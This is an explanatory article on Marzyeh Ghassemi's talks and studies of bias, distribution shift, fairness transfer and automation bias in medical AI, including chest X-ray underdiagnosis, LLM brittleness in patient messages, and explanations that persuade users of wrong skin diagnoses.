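# Marzyeh Ghassemi's public talks and interviews on trustworthy AI in medicine

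## Who is Marzyeh Ghassemi, and how does she say medical AI inherits bias?

Marzyeh Ghassemi is a computer scientist who builds machine-learning systems for medicine and studies how they fail. The electrical engineering and computer science department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT EECS) lists her as an associate professor and Germeshausen Career Development Professor. She leads Healthy ML, a research group that works on what it calls "robust, private and fair" models. In her public talks, she repeatedly argues that a model trained on medical records learns how hospitals treated patients, and that hospitals have treated some patients worse than others.

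Ghassemi's main public record goes back to 2019, when she taught at the University of Toronto and sat on a live panel about AI in medicine. Jacobs (2019) wrote up the panel for the Raw Talk podcast in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. An episode of the Women in Data Science podcast, *Applying Machine Learning to Understand and Improve Health*, also dates from her time in Toronto. After moving to MIT, she gave a TEDxMIT talk, *How open health data + AI can improve your life*, and Nadis (2022) profiled her work for MIT News in *The downside of machine learning in health care*. In the summer of 2023, she gave an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Taking the Pulse Of Ethical ML in Health*, and appeared in *Can AI Be Harmful?*, an episode of the medical journal NEJM AI's podcast. She explains most plainly how she thinks bias gets into a model in her April 2026 interview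 with the Boston public broadcaster GBH.

Ghassemi sees promise in medical AI. On the Toronto panel she described following senior doctors around intensive care units during her doctorate. A doctor would announce that a patient was going to die, though the patient looked to her just like the earlier ones. Pressed for a reason, the doctor would eventually recall one similar patient from the past. She argued that a model, which she called "a fancier calculator", could draw on every patient an institution had ever seen. Seven years later she told GBH she would focus on finding breast cancer before humans can see it, shortening the long wait for an endometriosis diagnosis, and working out which drugs to combine in diabetes. "I love developing AI systems," she told the Boston Globe, in a passage that MIT News reproduced, but she also warned that naive deployments would do harm.

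Ghassemi found the problem in her own models during her doctoral work at MIT, which used hospital data to predict what would happen to patients. She scored each model over all patients together, which was normal practice. Near the end of her doctorate, a member of her thesis committee asked whether she had checked how well the models worked for different groups of people. *Improving health, one machine learning system at a time* (Jarvis, 2024) identifies the questioner as Leo Celi, an MIT research scientist, who asked about gender, insurance type and self-reported race. Ghassemi checked and found that the models often did worse for groups such as Black women. She told Nadis that she had not expected disparities in health to show up directly as disparities in models. Researchers now use the term "subgroup performance" for how well a model does on one kind of patient. An average score is a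 poor guide to subgroup performance because a small group can fare much worse than everyone else and barely move the average.

### How a model picks up a shortcut

Her explanation starts with the records doctors write. Everybody accepts that a dog is a dog, she told Nadis, but physicians who trained at the same school can differ over a diagnosis. Instruments also add errors. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, mostly on light-skinned people, and the readings are less accurate for darker skin, especially when oxygen is low. On the Women in Data Science podcast, she pointed to end-of-life care, which is markedly more aggressive for minority patients. In the best-known case from outside her group, Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues showed that a widely used algorithm underestimated the health needs of Black patients. He revisited that work in KFF's *Is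 AI (Still) Biased?* (2026).

Ghassemi told GBH that models often learn a spurious correlation, or shortcut, from such data (the broadcaster's transcript has "asperius correlation"). For example, someone in a city park who sees an animal too far away to make out might decide it is a dog because of the setting. Her medical example is pneumonia. She said Black Americans often reach health care later than other Americans, so on average their pneumonia may be more advanced when they get a chest X-ray. A model trained on those X-rays learns to predict pneumonia in Black patients only when they are much sicker.

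A hypothetical example shows how late arrival can lead to missed diagnoses. Suppose a hospital X-rays 100 white and 100 Black patients who have pneumonia. Fifty of the white patients and 10 of the Black patients come early, with only a faint shadow on the lung. The rest come later, with an unmistakable one. In each group, another 50 people have a faint shadow for some harmless reason. A faint shadow therefore means pneumonia in 50 of 100 white patients but only 10 of 60 Black patients. Training pushes a model's scores towards frequencies like these because this lowers its average error. If race can also be detected from the image, the best-scoring model will give the same faint shadow a 50% chance of being pneumonia in a white patient and about 17% in a Black one. If the threshold for flagging pneumonia is 30%, the model catches every early case among the white patients and misses all ten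 among the Black patients.

The labels in this example are correct, and the percentages are right for that hospital. The correlation is spurious only in the sense that race is not a sign of pneumonia but a proxy for how long people waited, so it can change when waiting times do. If a new clinic opens and Black patients start to come early, a faint shadow in a Black patient will mean pneumonia far more often, but the model will still output 17%. A mismatch between the training data and the patients a model is used on is called distribution shift, and it also underlies failures at new hospitals. Ghassemi told the Toronto audience that after the Affordable Care Act changed how the US government paid doctors, doctors changed what they did, and the AUC of her group's models fell from 0.9 to 0.6. She described this as a drop from 90% to 60% accuracy, which is too generous to the models. AUC is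 the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

The first step in the pneumonia story, that Black patients have more advanced pneumonia by the time of the X-ray, is best taken as an illustration. Ghassemi gave no figure for it, and neither of the two imaging studies she relies on measured severity on arrival. Those studies do provide evidence for two later steps, that race can be identified from an X-ray and that X-ray models wrongly classify Black patients as healthy more often.

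She told a different pneumonia story in 2019 but declined to name the hospital, so nobody can check it. The hospital's risk score left out race and social circumstances, and administrators noticed more deaths among Black pneumonia patients than among white ones. Some of the attending doctors had assumed that poor Black patients with fever and shaking were in drug withdrawal, and withheld antibiotics. Here, unlike in the GBH example, the score had not picked up a racial shortcut, and much of the harm came from the doctors' assumptions.

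### Race in the image

A model can treat Black and white patients' X-rays differently only if it has some way to tell them apart. Radiologists had mostly assumed that X-rays do not show race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, including Ghassemi, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they still performed well on images from hospitals whose data was not used in training.

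The researchers spent most of the study looking for the cue that let models predict race from medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, hardly better than chance, and diagnoses alone reached 0.61 at most. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images. Masking the bone-density information made little difference. One ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole, and some signal remained even when the researchers shrank an X-ray to four pixels by four. They never found a feature that explained the signal, which makes it harder to remove.

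The result does not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) applied the same test to ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately. The race predictions transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders, meaning other traits that differ between the groups. However, in *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues reported that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

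Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race, but a network trained to find pneumonia might not use that information. Ghassemi addresses this in her slides for the US National Academies, *The Pulse Of Ethical Machine Learning in Multimodal Health Data*. Her group trained networks only to predict disease and still found demographic information inside them. The more of it a network encoded, the larger its performance gaps between groups tended to be. This correlation makes the shortcut explanation more likely, but it doesn't show that the race signal produced the errors.

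### The underdiagnosis study and its critics

The evidence for the gaps comes mainly from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, with Ghassemi as senior author. They used three public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (112,120). They trained a standard image network on each collection and on all three combined, five times each from different random starts, and averaged the results. They gave the network only the images, not the patients' race or sex.

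They concentrated on one label, "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients recorded as ill whom the model labels "no finding". For a subgroup *s*, this is P(Ŷ = 1 | *s*, Y = 0), where Y = 1 stands for a true "no finding" and Ŷ for the model's answer. In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, the model missed illness in Hispanic women more often than in white women.

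Only the Boston collection included data on race and insurance, and only for patients who had been in intensive care, so all the study's findings about race come from part of one hospital's data. The sex and age pattern also appeared in the Stanford data but partly reversed in the NIH data, where men and patients over 80 fared worst. However, the result for patients over 80 depended on 37 "no finding" images, and the NIH hospital admits people because they have an illness it is studying.

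Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the models wrongly labeled patients in the affected groups as healthy more often than other patients, and raised false alarms about them less often. They thought this looked like selective underdiagnosis, an amplified version of what some doctors already do, because a model that was simply less accurate for those groups would make more errors of both kinds. They conceded that their labels came from clinical records and might already contain this bias.

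*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022), a letter to *Nature Medicine*, which had published the study, explains the same pattern differently. Illness is more common in some groups than in others. In the Stanford data, "no finding" applied to 7% of white and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15% and 21% of those under 40. A model trained on many healthy young people will lean towards "healthy" for young people. If the same cut-off is used for everybody, that alone produces more missed illness and fewer false alarms among them, even if the records contain no unequal treatment. This explanation suits the age result particularly well, since historical neglect does not easily explain why a model would miss more illness in the young.

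The cause matters because the remedies differ. If groups differ only in how common illness is, developers can reweight the training data or adjust the cut-offs. If doctors have overlooked illness in one group, the labels are wrong, and the main remedy is for experts to label the images again. Bernhardt and colleagues added that the test images came from the same pool as the training images. If the labels are biased, a model that copies the bias will look fair on such a test, while a fair model will look biased because it finds illness that the labels miss. This second point has less force against the actual result than it seems, because a fair model would appear to raise too many false alarms about the neglected group, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw too few. The argument about prevalence is harder to answer, as is the complaint that the labels were noisy. Software had extracted them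 from radiologists' reports, and for "no finding" its agreement with radiologists was as low as 0.76 on the F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

A second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), raised a related objection, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both letters in the same journal that year. The 2021 paper had already given part of an answer. If a triage system sends ill Black patients to the back of the queue because illness is rarer in their group, they still wait. The paper also argued that separate cut-offs for each group are hard to estimate for small groups, multiply quickly once race, sex and age are combined, and may equalise error rates only by making the model worse for some patients. Bernhardt and colleagues did not suggest that the models were fair. The gap at a single cut-off therefore stands, as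 measured against imperfect labels, but it is unclear how much of it comes from unequal care. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) also reports gaps in a newer model, which links images with text. On the Boston data, its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. Illness is again unlikely to be equally common in the two groups.

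### Typos, tone and gender in patient messages

Ghassemi's recent work extends the theme to large language models, which some hospitals already use to draft replies to patients. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered 61 questions attached to synthetic cancer records and 147 health questions from Reddit, each in nine ways that left the medical facts unchanged. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe", added exclamations such as "wow", or put in typos, extra spaces or capitals. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered the messages, and the researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to come in, or to have a test or other resource. Language models can answer the same message differently each time, so the team counted only change beyond the variation they saw when a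 model answered the unaltered message again.

Advice on managing at home flipped 7.3 percentage points more often on average, and 12.9 points more often with colourful language. Flips towards staying at home rose by 4.6 points, and such flips in cases where clinicians had judged that the patient needed care rose by 4.1 points. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a test that reported only accuracy would not have shown the problem.

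MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* (June 2025) overstates two of the paper's findings. It reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but that range covers changes of advice in either direction, and the shift towards self-management was smaller. It also presents about 7 percent more errors for female patients as a general result, but in the paper that figure is for messages with extra spaces. Women still fared worse than men under most of the alterations in advice on whether to see a clinician.

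In the same article, Ghassemi said that language models are fragile to changes that human clinicians are not. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up study behind the remark, compared four models with 36 medical students, who were not yet clinicians. The students' decisions were steadier than the models' when gender or style changed. But the models were far more cautious to begin with and recommended self-management about 37% less often than the students, so their usual error in that study was to send too many people in for care.

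These findings are less clearly a case of inherited bias than the X-ray findings. Nobody in these studies traced the flips back to the models' training text, and Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues describe the behaviour as general brittleness, in which a given alteration does not necessarily push advice in a particular direction. They also tested GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now old models. A newer experiment suggests that the sensitivity persists and can also push advice in the opposite direction. According to SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026), Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang gave emergency cases to twenty teams of language models in October 2026, with and without the word "Black" in the patient's description. The teams triaged the Black version as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs, and the word made no difference in the other three.

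## Why does she say a good average score does not make a model safe at another hospital?

In January 2026, Ghassemi told MIT News that even if a developer trains models on large amounts of data and chooses the one with the best average, in a new setting that model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) illustrates her remark with chest X-ray models that move from one hospital to another.

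A model can have the best average and still do worst for most patients. Suppose a new hospital tries two models on 1,000 patients, who fall into two groups.

| | Group 1 (400 patients) | Group 2 (600 patients) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 390 right (97.5%) | 420 right (70%) | 810 right (81%) |
| Model B | 300 right (75%) | 450 right (75%) | 750 right (75%) |

Model A has the better overall score because it does much better in the smaller group, but B does better in Group 2, which has 60% of the patients. A hospital that looked only at the overall score would choose A and never learn that B makes 30 fewer errors in Group 2. A might still be the right choice if the hospital could have only one model, since it makes 60 fewer errors in total. Even in Group 2, A is right for most patients, only slightly fewer than B.

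### Accuracy-on-the-line

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Ghassemi co-authored, reports the experiments behind her statement. The group presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It challenges a reassuring pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. If researchers train many models on the same data and plot each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on data from somewhere new, the points usually fall close to a rising line. A buyer could then pick the model with the best score on the familiar data and expect it to stay near the top elsewhere.

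Many researchers also read the pattern as evidence that shortcuts do little harm in practice. If models relied heavily on, say, a marking that only one hospital puts on its X-rays (Jarvis's example), the models that did best at that hospital should often do worse than others elsewhere, but on average they mostly don't.

Salaudeen and other collaborators had already questioned this reading in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They argued that the usual benchmarks show the pattern because their "new" data doesn't include the changes that would make a shortcut fail. The NeurIPS paper instead examines different parts of the new data separately. Some of it resembles the training data, and better models do better there. In the rest, the shortcut may mislead, and the models that learned it best may do worst. If the first part dominates the average, the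 better models still appear to do better on the new data overall.

This is easier to see in wildlife photographs than in X-rays. The researchers trained models on pictures from cameras at three locations and tested them on pictures from a fourth. The pictures that fitted the rising line tended to show a bobcat in daylight in the middle of the frame, as in training, while those that didn't tended to show one partly hidden or in infrared.

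### How OODSelect searches for a reversal

The group's method, OODSelect, takes its name from "out-of-distribution" data, meaning data from a source the models did not train on. It starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per example from the new source. A cell holds 1 if the model classified the example correctly and 0 if it didn't. The researchers also record each model's accuracy on held-out data from the original source. Then they look for a set of new examples on which the models with the highest accuracy on the original source get the lowest scores.

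Here is a tiny version with three models and ten images.

| Model | Accuracy at home | Images 1–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right on all ten | Right on 1–3, 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 7 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Q | 80% | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 6 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| R | 70% | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | 5 of 10 | 5 of 5 |

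Over all ten images, the models keep their order from home. Over images 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, the order reverses.

With tens of thousands of images, nobody can try every subset. OODSelect therefore gives each image a weight between 0 (out) and 1 (in) and adjusts all the weights together, a little at a time, to make this quantity as small as possible:

corr(home accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

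The first term is the correlation across models, which runs from 1 (same order, on a straight line) to −1 (a perfect reversal). The second is a penalty that keeps the subset near a chosen size, S, and the researchers repeat the search for many values of S. Before computing the correlation, they rescale the accuracies with the probit, a standard transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

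A subset that shows a reversal can be much larger than the set of patients for whom the choice of model matters. In the small table, images 8 and 9 cause the entire reversal. All three models are right on images 1 to 3, so those images add the same amount to every model's count. A search for the largest subset that still shows a reversal will tend to include such neutral images.

### The chest X-ray result and her wording

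The X-ray models had to detect whether an image showed any abnormal finding. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 of them on four collections, from Stanford, the US National Institutes of Health, Spain and Vietnam, and tested them on 71,433 images from the Boston hospital whose data Ghassemi's group has often used. Across all the Boston images, the correlation between a model's accuracy on its original data and its accuracy in Boston was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on their original data tended to do worse on those images. The subset is 77% of the total, though the paper also gives the share as 75%, which is the upper end of Ghassemi's range.

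The lower end comes from PACS, a non-medical collection of images of everyday objects, such as dogs and guitars, in several artistic styles. Models trained on its photographs, paintings and cartoons were tested on its sketches. The largest reversed subset had 250 of the 3,929 sketches, or 6%, and its correlation only just reached −0.30, the researchers' cut-off for a reversal. When they compared only the models' rank order, which stops a few extreme models from driving the result, the correlation was positive, at 0.35. They warn that a selection this small may not be informative. In a set of tumour slides from one hospital, the reversed subset of 60,000 images, about 40% of the total, also has a negative correlation (−0.62) but a positive rank correlation (0.28).

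The X-ray result is better supported, though not at the size Ghassemi quotes. For 55,000 images, the paper's appendix gives a correlation of −0.46, weaker than in the main text, and a rank correlation of −0.32. Models with higher home scores tended to do worse on those images, but the top model at home could easily rank in the middle. At 40,000 images, or 56% of the total, the correlation is −0.97 and the rank correlation −0.98, so the order of the models is almost reversed. The data firmly support a claim that the best models at home could be among the worst on about half of the new X-rays, but they don't support "the worst model for 75 percent."

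Ghassemi said "could", but Jarvis drops the hedge and reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at the second. Even if the models' ranking reversed completely on a subset of patients, the model that had been best could still be right about most of them. In the tumour slides, every model still did better than chance on the subset where the ranking reversed. The researchers describe the rising line as "often" an artifact of averaging in one version of their abstract, but write that it "can be" one in the conference proceedings version (Salaudeen and colleagues).

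### Would any search find an odd subset?

A sceptic could object that an optimiser with 71,433 images to choose from will find a strange subset regardless of what the models have learned. Salaudeen and colleagues offer several replies of varying strength.

They drew random subsets of the same sizes, and the correlation stayed strongly positive, at about 0.84 for most of the larger ones. This rules out small samples as the cause, but it doesn't really answer the objection, because the random subsets weren't chosen by a search. They also built sets from the images that the most models got wrong. The correlation was zero for the smallest of these sets and as positive as in the full data for the largest, so OODSelect does more than collect difficult cases.

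Their best reply is a test on models not used in the search. They used 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to tune the method, and the last 20% to measure the correlation. The reversal still appeared in the last group, where it should have vanished if the optimiser had only exploited accidents in the first group's errors. They also separated whole families of network designs, searching with one family and testing on another. The reversal was weaker but remained.

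I don't think this settles what causes the reversal, because the X-ray labels are noisy. A better model is more likely to give the true answer on a mislabelled image, which then counts as an error in the table, so wrong labels can produce a reversal without any shortcut. The correlation of −0.44 among the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays fits that explanation, but it also fits others. The researchers also tested their finding on held-out models but not on held-out patients. They showed that unseen models reverse their order on the same images, but we don't yet know whether new patients at the same hospital would include a similar group that anybody could identify in advance.

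The medical records give some hints about who is in the subset. Its sex and race mix differed from that of the full Boston data, and images with a pleural condition (affecting the lining of the lungs) were seven percentage points more common. Models that improved overall got worse on pleural conditions and on enlargement of the central chest. But the differences in the subset are modest, and no short description identifies the affected patients.

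The finding may not carry over to every kind of model either. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that link images with text and had received no special training on any of these collections. These models' accuracy on the selected X-rays correlated strongly with their accuracy on the original sources (0.94). The researchers warn against taking this as robustness, because both sets of images were new to those models, or perhaps both were already in their training data. The result does suggest that the reversal is specific to models that share a particular training set. Outside medicine, *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) reports that model rankings under distribution shift were moderately to strongly preserved on several molecular prediction tasks but barely preserved on two protein datasets.

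### Why a hospital could not easily run the search

A hospital that buys one product has results for only one model, and a correlation across models needs many. For the tumour slides, the researchers needed about 610 models before adding another made no noticeable difference to the overall correlation. They trained up to 4,200 per dataset and describe the work as computationally intensive. They have published the subsets they found, so other researchers don't have to repeat the search, but those subsets come from public benchmarks and don't show which of a hospital's own patients would fall into a similar subset.

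The hospital would also need correct diagnoses for thousands of its own images. If it had them, it could use a much simpler method and count a product's errors separately for groups it already knows about, such as older women or patients imaged on one scanner. That would miss groups nobody has thought of, which OODSelect tries to find.

It would also show whether the product's overall performance had dropped. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy people they correctly clear) on outside data. Their sensitivity (the share of ill people they catch) stayed above 85% in most of the outside tests. A hospital could therefore see many more false alarms from a model that still catches most disease.

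### Fairness corrections at other hospitals

A developer might look beyond the average score, measure the gaps between groups of patients, and correct them before selling the model. Ghassemi's group had tested this approach earlier. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, covering four labels ("no finding", fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung and enlarged heart), four ways of grouping patients (age, race, sex, and sex and race together) and six training methods. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the rate at which a model missed illness. With ordinary training, this gap reached 30 percentage points between age groups.

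Some of the training methods gave more weight to groups that were rare or that the model served badly. Others tried to remove the demographic information. They used a second network to guess the patient's group from the first network's internal features, and penalised the first network whenever the guess was right. These corrections worked at the original hospital. For enlarged heart, for example, ordinary training left a gap of about 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, and the corrected models could close it with a similar AUC.

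The researchers then tested the models on five other collections. Overall AUC carried over well, as accuracy-on-the-line would predict, but fairness did so much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was positive but weak in three more and stronger in the other eight. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, it was almost perfect (0.98). Fairness at one hospital sometimes carries over to another, but a buyer can't tell from the developer's figures whether it will. Only one of the five outside collections, Stanford's, recorded race, so the results about race rest on one outside test.

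One model went the other way, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford it wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate. In Boston that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The change of hospital was enough to produce this gap, without anyone adding a new bias.

Ghassemi told Trafton, who covered the study for MIT News, that most models train on data from one hospital or one source and are "then deployed widely". She also said that on familiar data, existing methods can shrink the gaps "without making significant trade-offs in overall performance". The study found this for AUC. But for "no finding", fairer models had lower average precision and F1 scores, and their calibration differed more between groups. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk, so a score of 30% could correspond to a different actual risk for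 a man than for a woman. I consider that a significant trade-off for a doctor who reads the score as a probability.

Yang and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They compared ways of choosing a model using only data from the original hospital, and checked the results in 42 outside tests. Choosing the model whose internal features revealed the least about patients' demographics gave smaller gaps in those tests than choosing the model that looked fairest at the original hospital. Of the training methods, the one that removes demographic information did best. But small gaps are not always the right goal. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, including Salaudeen, warn in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect a population with real disparities.

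### Predicting complications in pregnancy

Ghassemi's group has since tried to build models that are more likely to work elsewhere. *Could AI be used to predict pregnancy complications?* (McCormick, 2026) describes a December 2026 study that Ghassemi co-led with Yeyi Zhu of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, part of a large US health system. The team began with more than 800 published papers on machine learning for pregnancy complications. Many earlier models needed specialised data, or came from studies with such strict entry criteria that the models did poorly on different patients. Many also identified a disease the patient already had, though forecasting it would have been more useful.

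The new models used information that clinics already collect, such as vital signs, laboratory results, age, education and a measure of social vulnerability. The data covered more than 400,000 pregnancies over ten years. The team tried to predict seven outcomes: preeclampsia (a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy), gestational hypertension, gestational diabetes, preterm birth, stillbirth, placental abruption (in which the placenta separates too early) and babies small for their gestational age. They then checked the models on a smaller dataset from All of Us, a research project of the US National Institutes of Health.

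This check helps catch a model that works only for Kaiser's patients, though it uses only one outside dataset. Cassandra Parent, a doctoral student and the paper's first author, told McCormick that the team wanted to separate what could change "literally today" from what would need more information. She named gestational diabetes, preeclampsia and gestational hypertension as the predictions that could make a clinical difference at an affordable cost.

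## How does she say AI advice sways clinicians and patients?

Most of the models described so far only give advice, so a doctor or patient still makes the decision and could in principle catch the model's mistakes. Ghassemi argues that people often don't, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Her group has tested this in two large experiments, one with calls to a crisis hotline and one with photographs of skin.

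### The emergency-call experiment

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a web experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious hotline, all about a man in a mental health crisis, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Different participants therefore read the same summary with the man's identity changed, so a consistent difference in their decisions had to come from his identity or from advice that depended on it.

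One group of participants received no advice. The other four received advice from a biased or unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model, in either a prescriptive or a descriptive style. The researchers made the biased version by training GPT-2 further on just 2,000 short sentences, after which it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Prescriptive advice told participants what to do ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), while descriptive advice flagged the call for risk of violence and left the action to them. According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, participants did not know which version they had, or even that the model could be biased.

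The table gives the odds of calling the police for one group of men divided by the odds for the comparison group.

| Advice | Clinicians: African-American vs white | Clinicians: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | Non-experts: African-American vs white | Non-experts: Muslim vs religion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased, prescriptive | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
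| Biased, descriptive | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and only the figures in the middle row differ reliably from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30 of every 100 white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40 of every 100 African-American men in the same situation. The true effect on clinicians could be much smaller, since the 95% confidence intervals start at 1.06 for race and 1.01 for religion.

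The figures for how often people followed the model are firmer evidence that wording matters. When the biased model told clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it did not. A flag from the same model had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87). For non-experts, the odds ratios were 3.82 for the instruction and 0.99 for the flag.

But descriptive advice also weakened the unbiased model's influence. Its flags raised clinicians' odds of calling the police by a factor of 1.57, compared with 2.74 for its prescriptive advice. The flags had no clear effect on non-experts, which suggests that they protected this group mainly because non-experts took little notice of any flag. Adam and colleagues did not score decisions as right or wrong, so the experiment can't show how much good advice people lost this way.

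Participants showed no bias before they received advice. However, the summaries stated race and religion outright, and Adam and colleagues concede that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have drawn out prejudice. Adam told MIT EECS that the result "doesn't mean that humans are not biased". Descriptive advice let people keep their original judgment, which is an advantage only if that judgment was fair.

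### Explanations for skin diagnoses

Explainable AI methods accompany a prediction with reasons, such as a heat map, similar cases or a written explanation. Developers often hope these will help people notice a model's mistakes. Ghassemi has doubted this since at least 2021, when she co-wrote *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Xu, Hu and colleagues, with Ghassemi as senior author, tested such methods in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025).

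*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title. The detailed figures below come from the preprint. Xu repeated the two most important, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article his department, Columbia DBMI, published to accompany the study.

The study had two parts. In the first, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students each looked at 12 photographs of various skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. In both parts, half the images showed light skin and half dark.

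Everybody saw a prediction from an image model. Depending on the group, it came with a confidence level only, a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, three similar images, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles images and text, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the image model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to list the reasons for that diagnosis as briefly as possible, including only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V was not asked whether the diagnosis was correct, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made it sound more confident.

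In one case the image model had mistaken an unusual but benign mole for melanoma. The explanation followed the standard melanoma checklist and described the two halves of the mole as mismatched. Few of the explanations included signs that were absent from the image, but they often relied on criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly.

### What the advice did for lay people

With AI, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all the improvement came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. On melanomas, accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from no change.

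Zewe (2026) covered the study for MIT News in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Ghassemi told Zewe that non-experts did better because they relied on the models, and that a wrong prediction harms their performance more than a right one improves it. The average still improved, she said, because her team had trained very good models for this task. In the preprint, each participant saw ten images on which the AI was right and two on which it was wrong. As a check on her explanation, the last column of the table below uses the preprint's figures to give the AI accuracy at which gains and losses would cancel out, if the effects in the first two columns stayed the same.

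| What lay people saw | Change when AI was right (points) | Change when AI was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

For written explanations, ten gains of 13.4 points and two losses of 21.1 average to a gain of about 7.7 points. The gain would vanish if the AI were right in fewer than about 61% of cases, since 0.61 × 13.4 roughly equals 0.39 × 21.1. In practice the effects would probably change, because people might follow a model less after seeing it fail often, and a weaker model would make mistakes on different images.

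Ghassemi's comparison is right for all four kinds of advice, but that doesn't mean wrong advice is more persuasive than right advice. Suppose lay people started with about 70% of answers right on both sets of images. When the AI was right, 30 answers in 100 were initially wrong, and written explanations corrected 13 of them, or 45%. When the AI was wrong, 70 in 100 were initially right, and the explanations made 21 of them wrong, or 30%. On these assumptions, wrong advice lowered accuracy more than right advice raised it because people started with more right answers than wrong ones.

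The table also shows that written explanations produced the largest losses, but on average they did better than a prediction alone whenever the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases. Below that level, neither kind of advice helped. The average counts both kinds of error equally, though, and mistaking a melanoma for a mole is far worse than making an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

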